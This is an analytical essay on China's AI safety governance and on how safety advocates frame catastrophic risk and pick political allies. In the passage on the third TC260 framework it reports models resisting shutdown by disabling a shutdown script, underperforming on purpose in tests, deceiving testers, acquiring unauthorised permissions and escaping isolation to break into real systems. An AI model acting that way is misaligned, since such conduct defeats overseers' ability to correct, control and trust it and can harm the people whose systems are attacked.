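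The term "red lines" is better evidence of the scientists' influence than "control" because it is more distinctive. It also appears in the document that launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, alongside a proposal for warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

CnAISDA calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for that role during 2024, and some already claimed it on their websites. The winners formed CnAISDA as a network of existing bodies, centred on Tsinghua, and launched it alongside the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget, and the website was only in English. They think the government backed CnAISDA largely because China wanted a seat in international discussions,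 though this doesn't mean the scientists were insincere.

The CnAISDA network may already be losing its purpose. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace it as China's main channel abroad. That organisation now exists in Shanghai. Xi called it a milestone in his July 2026 speech and did not mention CnAISDA. He spoke mostly about training and shared technology for developing countries, so the scientists may find the new organisation less open to discussing extinction.

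### One word for safety and security

CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. The word translated as "safety" is *anquan*, which also means "security". It can refer to protection from accidents, hackers, foreign armies or politically embarrassing statements.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so official translators have to choose how to render it. Xi (2026), in *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*, uses *anquan* throughout. In the English version, Xi (2026), in *Full text*, wants AI to be "secure and controllable", then describes China's emphasis on "safety and security". He also uses *anquan* when he objects to countries that stretch the concept of national security too far, a complaint aimed at policies like the American chip controls.

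The argument is easy to adopt because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security." Party documents have balanced "development and *anquan*" for years, so officials can include runaway AI under *anquan* without new vocabulary or any admission that they had missed something. A Chinese body could also move from safety to security without changing its name, whereas Britain had to rename its AI Safety Institute.

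Broad official wording makes it hard to verify whether China's leaders have adopted AI safety arguments. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a party meeting that sets economic and social policy for the following years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", a phrase that fits several readings. Some people in the AI safety community took it as a sign that leaders cared about frontier models. The goal's placement near pandemics in the decision supports that reading, but it also appears near cybersecurity, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A provincial official then wrote in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, that the goal called for research on the controllability of large general-purpose models.

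### Three versions of a framework

The most detailed official account of the danger comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. The committee has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

The first version already included the risk of AI becoming autonomous and trying to seize control from people, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted. The second also warned that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and advised developers to exclude such sensitive material from training data, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). A new appendix put human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click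 control" for extreme situations. This is a modest remedy, since such controls might fail if a model resists shutdown.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the second version had brought existential risks into policy. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called it a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website, which China Daily (2025) quoted. Wang also said that it protected national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. A Western safety researcher would share the goal of human survival, but might worry about what the party does in the name of social stability.

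The third version appeared on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped to draft it under the regulator's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control partly as a present-day defect, grouping it with made-up answers. To finish a task, a model may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed passage cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, models that deliberately underperformed in tests, and models that escaped isolation to improve their scores and broke into real systems. The passage names no company, but the last example closely matches the American break-ins that summer.

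The preface to the Chinese cybersecurity committee's document also warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself recursively, and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can predict or control. This is close to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

One sentence in the framework, repeated word for word from Xi's July speech, calls for keeping AI under human control through laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Three of those four items had come from the Politburo session of April 2025. Once the leader has said such a thing, technical staff can safely spend time and money working out what it means, which may be the most useful thing the scientists have gained.

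The same document contains reasons for caution. It describes innovation as the first priority. It promises to "actively study" shared guidelines on catastrophic risk, although, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) pointed out, TC260 had called for such guidelines the year before. Its list of *anquan* risks inherent in AI includes unnamed countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. This unusual bundling puts a complaint about American trade policy a few pages from a warning about models that deceive their testers.

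### What companies must do

None of the three frameworks is binding. But China regulates AI heavily and began earlier than most countries, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Sheehan and Singer find that the main reason for these rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

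| Measure | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, 2021–2023 | Registration, security assessments, political content | Binding |
| Labelling rules, in effect since September 2025 | Marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Binding |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026 | State support for AI, plus a general call for risk monitoring and supervision | Law, but no specific duty to test for catastrophe |
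| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | About thirty risks in the second version, including weapons and loss of control | Guidance |
| AI industry alliance's safety commitments | Company practices, modelled on the promises made at Seoul | Voluntary |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, 2025 | Thresholds for misuse and loss of control | Voluntary |

China's chatbot rules are much more precise about refusing questions than about long-term risks. A company must register a chatbot that could influence opinion with the regulator before offering it to the public. A TC260 document from early 2024 set out how to assess the service. The company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The model must also answer nearly all of a second set of questions, so that it can't pass by refusing everything.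 The same document told companies to pay attention to the long-term risks of models that might deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, but it gave no test or pass mark for those risks.

Registration is still routine. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) links to notices of newly registered services in Beijing and Shanghai between June and September 2026.

Guidance in China can quickly become binding, which is the best argument against dismissing the frameworks. TC260 published a plan for technical standards four months after the first version of the framework, and some of the labelling standards took effect within the year. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would. But the first standards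 were on labelling, which also helps the party police information. The passages on loss of control have not yet led to comparable standards.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the industry alliance's commitments, which the industry ministry guided. It is hard to judge how much these commitments are worth. AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. The same think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control. It ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, a judgment many officials in Washington and London would share.

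### Talks with Washington

Despite their countries' rivalry, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to new talks on AI safety. Official contact on AI risk had lapsed after a single meeting in Geneva in 2024 and that year's agreement on nuclear weapons. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported the new talks because they would reveal China's advances and weaknesses.

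The first session took place in New York in September. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that it was led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who were there to negotiate over trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) lists the other business as tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council. Trade officials have their leaders' confidence and meet often, so including AI in their talks gave it a reliable place on the agenda, but a quarrel over tariffs could also end the discussion of AI.

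Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had settled on the term "super intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

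If an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably assume that a US spy agency had sent it. A prompt warning through an incident channel could prevent retaliation. Bessent said either side should be able to send such a warning, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. To send a warning, a government would also have to admit that one of its own companies had lost control of an AI system.

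The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi asked for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would be broader than the 2024 agreement, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to briefly checking a screen.

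On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the US-China AI dialogue as due that month. Its author, Gilad Abiri, wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Their public agreements so far cover conversation, warnings and weapons, but not pre-release requirements.

### Did the party sideline its experts?

In his thesis *Existential Risk*, Kalish (2025) compares the AI safety community's record in the United States and China and concludes that it failed to win lasting influence in either country. The community had most of the features of what Haas calls an epistemic community, but great-power competition limited what it could achieve. Kalish argues that Chinese policy put ideological conformity and national security first.

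Kalish's cases end in 2024, before the April 2025 Politburo session, CnAISDA, the second and third frameworks and the new talks. Several analysts of the earlier events saw real progress. Singer and two colleagues called CnAISDA a significant victory for people who had long warned of catastrophe, and thought those people might be influencing Xi. Elmgren, one of the two colleagues, was more guarded a few months later. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, 2025) stressed the obstacles to turning the new body's ambitions into influence.

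MIRI is more hopeful. Its memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), collects statements from Xi, other senior officials and the scientists, including a Chinese ambassador's 2023 demand that mankind keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI wants an international halt, which would need China's participation, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs. The quotations show that Chinese officials have used the language of loss of control for years, but not what Beijing would give up for a treaty.

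Kalish's account has held up well on political control. The rules that set pass marks still concern content, and those about catastrophe are still not binding. But the account now looks too bleak about lasting influence. Loss of control has stayed in the framework through three editions, each describing it in more detail, while a new American president revoked the equivalent order in a day. A party with no electoral rival can neglect an expert's idea for years, but it is less likely to drop the idea because an opponent had adopted it.

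His claim about rivalry needs the most revision. Competition with the United States helped the scientists get their institute, because Beijing wanted a place in a discussion its rivals had started. It did not end their contacts abroad. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay, argues that joint research on AI governance grew while cooperation on policy broke down. Rivalry still limits the results, since neither government has accepted a rule that would slow its own companies.

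China could settle much of this argument quickly. Its regulator already decides which chatbots may go on sale, and it could add a test for deception or self-replication to registration without an election or a legislative vote. The test would miss models that companies use only internally, and nobody has a reliable one yet. But the regulator set a 95% pass mark for political questions within months of its generative AI rules, while three editions of the framework include no pass mark for loss of control.

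## Whether to lead with catastrophe: the evidence and the dispute over alliances

Chinese scientists who worry about advanced AI have to persuade Communist Party leaders and the officials around them. Their counterparts in democracies also have to persuade voters, or at least politicians who worry about voters, and they disagree about which danger to mention first. Some would say plainly that AI could kill everyone. Others would start with jobs or children, which people already care about, and hope that the resulting rules also cover catastrophe.

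### Experiments on messages

Two studies have tested which AI harms best motivate the public to act, and extinction came last in both. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked Americans which messages would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, proposed randomised experiments on a similar question in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* and reported a British trial in March 2026. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi instead asked whether stories about extinction make people care less about the harms AI already causes, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

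| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab | Hoes and Gilardi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults | 10,800 Americans and Britons |
| Design | Repeated choice between messages | Randomised trial with texts about AI harms | Three randomised experiments with news headlines |
| Outcome | Ranking of six themes | Index of willingness to act | Concern about catastrophe and about present harms |
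| Result for extinction | Lowest of the six | 14, against 100 for environmental harm | More concern about catastrophe, no less about present harms |

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each of the 15 questions showed respondents four of the 18 messages at random and asked them to pick the most and least compelling, which stopped them from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so the misuse part of the catastrophic-risk argument seems to have some appeal on the right that the extinction part lacks.

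A forced choice shows which message people prefer, but not whether any message works, since one theme would have come last even if all 18 had moved people strongly. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. In the same team's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as political, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

The British trial is better evidence about cause and effect, and it doesn't support leading with job loss. Job loss scored 58 on the index and harm to relationships 38, both far below environmental harm, which the American study hadn't tested. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The index only compares harms with one another, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people who read about it were ready to act.

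Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons messages about extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with things they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

All three studies also predate Claude Mythos and the break-ins of summer 2026. Loss of control may feel less abstract now that OpenAI's agents have attacked a real company. AI was a low priority for the public when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote, but the exit poll Gage cites suggests this has changed.

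Trippenbach and colleagues still want rules on catastrophic risk. They hope that anger about harms such as a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot will lead to compulsory testing, audits and liability, which would then apply to larger dangers too. They accept that it might instead lead only to an age limit for chatbots. The data-centre votes of 2026 look more like the second outcome, since none of them applied to the models.

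### Saying extinction plainly

A message that ranks last with the public may still persuade legislators. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI thinks safety advocates have made persuasion needlessly complicated. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes a simple process of getting people's attention and then informing them. ControlAI reaches the public through ads and politicians through cold emails. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction and superintelligence.

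Alfour wants policy groups to make sure their members mention extinction whenever they talk to politicians. He thinks they shouldn't yet worry about the Overton window, the range of ideas a politician can support without seeming extreme.

Three in four is an impressive rate, even if lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more open to the message than the rest. It's also surprising, because conversations usually change minds very little. In experiments by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, careful ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Perhaps ControlAI had an easier task because many of the lawmakers had no existing view on superintelligence. Signing a campaign statement is also much easier for a politician than voting for a law that companies oppose.

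Diplomats seem to hear even less about the subject than legislators. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, reports a keyword search of the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI governance. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 submissions, but only 32 discussed biological risk, 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover".

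The last figure is the most striking but also the least informative, because "takeover" is the AI safety community's own jargon and a submission can warn about losing control of AI without using it. The author, who runs an organisation that briefs officials, also tells readers to discount the argument for that reason. Still, it's hard to explain the low count for "superintelligence" in the same way.

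Some of this silence is deliberate. According to the essay, about ten organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation, and most of them had signed a public call for red lines on AI. They worried that officials would dismiss the whole text if it mentioned a risk the officials didn't believe in, so they named no risks in the final version, not even cyber-attacks. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks and then sent its own submission, which did name the risks.

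Who delivers the message affects how many people hear it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million. Nobody knows how many viewers changed their minds.

Warning plainly of catastrophe can backfire if the danger is slow to appear. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, points out that advocates usually hedge carefully, but officials remember the dire scenario and forget the hedges. Some officials left early briefings with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens. When tests found that the models of the day gave little such help, the advocates lost credibility. The damage doesn't seem to have lasted, at least in Washington, where security officials responded quickly to Mythos.

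Fear can also lead people to do things that no campaign wants. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack in spring 2026 that safety groups condemned and some opponents of AI celebrated. The article suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anxiety into political action.

### The distraction argument

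Many civil-society groups would refuse to lead with extinction even if it polled well, because they think it draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas trace this public dispute to the pause letter of March 2023. Some of the most deeply felt criticism of the letter came from researchers who also worked on the dangers of AI but thought it favoured speculative risks over harms the industry was already causing.

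Loi, Müller and Spielkamp set out this position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists and effective altruists reason about them.

Part of that reasoning is arithmetic. If a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and the calculation includes the trillions of people who might live in the future, the policy will appear more valuable than anything a government could do for people alive today. Loi and colleagues object that the probability comes from expert opinion about something unprecedented, not from a measured frequency. They also think rights and dignity don't belong in such a sum, because no benefit to some people, however large, can cancel a violation of someone else's rights.

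This is a reasonable criticism of longtermism, but the catastrophic-risk argument need not rely on future generations. A 1% chance of killing all roughly eight billion people alive today is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and killing them would violate their rights on any theory. The doubt about where the 1% comes from still applies.

Loi and colleagues also complain that people who discuss superintelligence treat it as inevitable, which leads the public to debate how to align such a system rather than whether anyone should build one. This criticism fits some AI companies well, but not ControlAI or MIRI, which want governments to forbid superintelligence because they think people have a choice about building it.

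Their political claim is that extinction is a convenient subject for companies. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about them. So a company can fund research on the distant danger and look responsible while avoiding liability for harms such as discrimination. But this works only as long as the talk doesn't lead to binding restrictions. A pause would cost AI companies a great deal, and the export order on Claude Fable 5 took a product off the market.

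Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, had already answered an earlier version of the distraction argument, which they reconstructed from articles and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. Technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves.
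3. Companies frame public discussion around the future.
4. Politicians concentrate on legislation for future systems.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the real harms of today.

Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by downplaying dangers. Companies do worry about present harms when these threaten their brands, which is why Google withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk.

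They answer the second premise by arguing that attention isn't a fixed quantity, so concern about one risk can increase interest in others. They concede some competition. For instance, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning a model's training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the reply, works at the Future of Life Institute. But Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support the reply on public opinion, at least for people who read a few headlines. Years of frightening coverage could have a different effect.

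The reply is less convincing about institutions. The public can become more concerned about several risks at once, but an agency has a limited budget, and a regulator requires companies to assess only a short list of risks. Within months of Swoboda and colleagues' paper, rights groups had lost ground in both Britain's institute and the EU's Code, while both still covered loss of control. Talk of extinction wasn't the only cause, but these groups have good reason to be wary of this alliance.

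### Shared grievances

Populists propose avoiding the quarrel by campaigning against AI companies and treating both kinds of harm as results of the companies' power. A senior adviser to Guardrails Alliance who managed Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York makes this case in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026). The adviser argues that any rule that really reduces existential risk will also reduce AI companies' profits, as will rules against replacing workers without compensation or putting chatbots in schools. The adviser concludes that safety advocates are in the same fight as the labour movement and should borrow its methods.

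In October, Guardrails Action threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

This approach has the advantage that voters don't need an opinion about superintelligence. Its weakness is that laws that reduce AI companies' profits don't necessarily improve safety. A tax on those profits or a ban on chatbots in schools would cost the companies a lot of money without making any model easier to control.

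The safety community would also be a junior partner. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes Anton Leicht saying that environmental and labour groups "have bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies than catastrophic risks", so they'll probably win when the aims conflict. The article's example is the launch of a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, where Sanders talked at length about existential risk but Ocasio-Cortez applied the word "existential" to deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement. If she succeeds Sanders as leader of the populist left, the movement may keep using the word but no longer mean existential risk by it.

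The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls partnerships like this *conflationary alliances*. In a 2023 essay on the word "consciousness", he described them as alliances in which people support the same cause because they each mean something different by its central term. The ambiguity makes the alliance larger and gives members a reason not to define the term, since a definition might drive supporters away.

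"Safety" means extinction risk to one faction and bias and discrimination to another, according to Gage's guide to the vocabulary of AI politics. This ambiguity did little harm while the alliance against federal preemption was only blocking bills, but anyone writing a law has to define its terms.

Some people in the safety community have a more basic objection to vagueness. They think the policies that would help, such as an international pause, are so drastic that politicians will adopt them only if they understand the danger. Supporters who joined because of electricity bills might accept cheaper electricity instead of those policies.

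Leicht had opposed mass mobilisation before the populists arrived. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the community had mostly worked behind the scenes for years. When some advocates proposed a popular movement in 2025, Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that they were "summoning spirits" they could not control. Trippenbach and colleagues partly agree. They would avoid a movement devoted only to catastrophic risk, but they think politicians won't stand up to the industry without some kind of public pressure.

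### Separate groups for each camp

Leicht proposes building many organisations instead of one alliance. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies go public, and expects many of them to want to spend money on safety. Few groups in Washington can use that money well now, and those few have much the same strategy. Leicht would rather have one group that can talk to security hawks, another for moderates who like technology, and another for left-wing populists who won't deal with anyone close to the AI companies.

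There are two practical reasons for this. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so both parties have to be able to explain a safety law to their own supporters. A small, recognisable cluster of donors is also easy to attack. Leicht argues that opponents with a clear target can cancel out a large campaign with a fraction of its budget. The new groups would sometimes fight one another, which he considers healthier than "a strong consensus on weakly-held beliefs".

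Defenders of a single coalition reply that Democrats will write most technology regulation, and that no Democrat can win a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. They conclude that donors should join the existing alliance or spend their money on something else. Leicht takes this argument seriously but thinks it overrates money, because once a politician has a message that works and enough support to keep using it, millions more in donations mostly buy more expensive advertisements.

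But separate groups wouldn't necessarily be harder to attack. Many would depend on donations from employees of the same few companies, and donations to super PACs are public. A Republican senator who learns that a hawkish group and a socialist one have the same donors may trust neither. The groups could also recruit champions who want incompatible things, as Sanders and Steve Bannon do on China.

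### Accepting partisanship

Leicht wants to keep AI safety from belonging to one party. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (posting as garrison, 2026) thinks the worry about partisanship is exaggerated now that regulating AI companies is popular. Lovely argues that taking up a popular cause makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse. Lovely's examples include Donald Trump's retreats on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis, both after fierce partisan criticism. When Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right agreed with him while insulting him.

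These examples involve policies that voters had already turned against, so they don't show what happens when one party takes up an issue on which many people have no firm opinion. American climate politics is a discouraging precedent, because Republican voters became much less concerned than Democrats as the issue became associated with Democrats. Aggressive regulation of AI companies may be popular enough to avoid the same split. Voters are much less familiar with the idea of a treaty to pause frontier development, and could still take their view of it from their party.

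Lovely doesn't want to abandon the right and supports funding conservative groups that work on AI risk. He also thinks Trump may be the only person who could bring about a pause. He and Leicht therefore disagree mostly about how to influence a president from the other party. Leicht would send people who share the president's politics, while Lovely would make inaction unpopular. Democrats will run Congress from January while Trump stays in office, so any new AI law will probably need some of both approaches.

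### Whether Anthropic is an ally

Choosing partners is hardest with Anthropic, which came out of the AI safety community and still employs many of its members. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, released another calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO". The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

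The signers are an odd mix of safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants a moratorium on superintelligence. Steven Pinker has been a well-known sceptic. Swoboda and colleagues quote his 2019 remark that the way to deal with a malevolent "Doomsday Computer" is simply not to build one.

This looks like one of Critch's alliances. A safety researcher can sign because they think Anthropic's models are dangerous, and an accelerationist because they think the company's warnings are hypocritical and lead to regulation. The long list of names therefore shows that Anthropic has critics on every side, but not that they agree on what the company should do. The organisers aren't entirely neutral, since the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI.

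Anthropic holds that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so the world is better off with careful developers at the frontier. In its view, a company that stopped alone would mostly give its lead to less careful ones. Anthropic therefore prefers rules that bind everyone, and it has argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

A laboratory can refuse to stop alone and still support a pause for all without contradicting itself. But every laboratory can use the same reasoning, and each one that does gives the others more reason to keep going. The argument also sets no limit on how much risk a careful laboratory may take to stay ahead.

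Critics explain the company's support for regulation more simply, as self-interest. In the AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, co-director Amba Kak says that AI companies can no longer oppose every rule, so each is trying to get into "the driver's seat". The Guardrails Alliance adviser calls a bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 "milquetoast" and expects a company with shareholders to put profit first. Even honest support from a company can hurt a proposal. Leicht recalls in a 2024 essay that civil-society critics treated testing requirements as regulatory capture partly because leading developers wanted them too.

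Anthropic's support for safety laws has been real but qualified. It got California's SB 1047 weakened and then cautiously supported it, and it later backed Illinois's mandatory audits. Safety advocates can reasonably work with it on audits and incident reports, which a large company can afford. They have much less reason to count on its support for a law that might stop its own training runs. By its own reasoning, Anthropic should accept such a law if it also bound every competitor, including those in China, but it has not yet had to make that choice.
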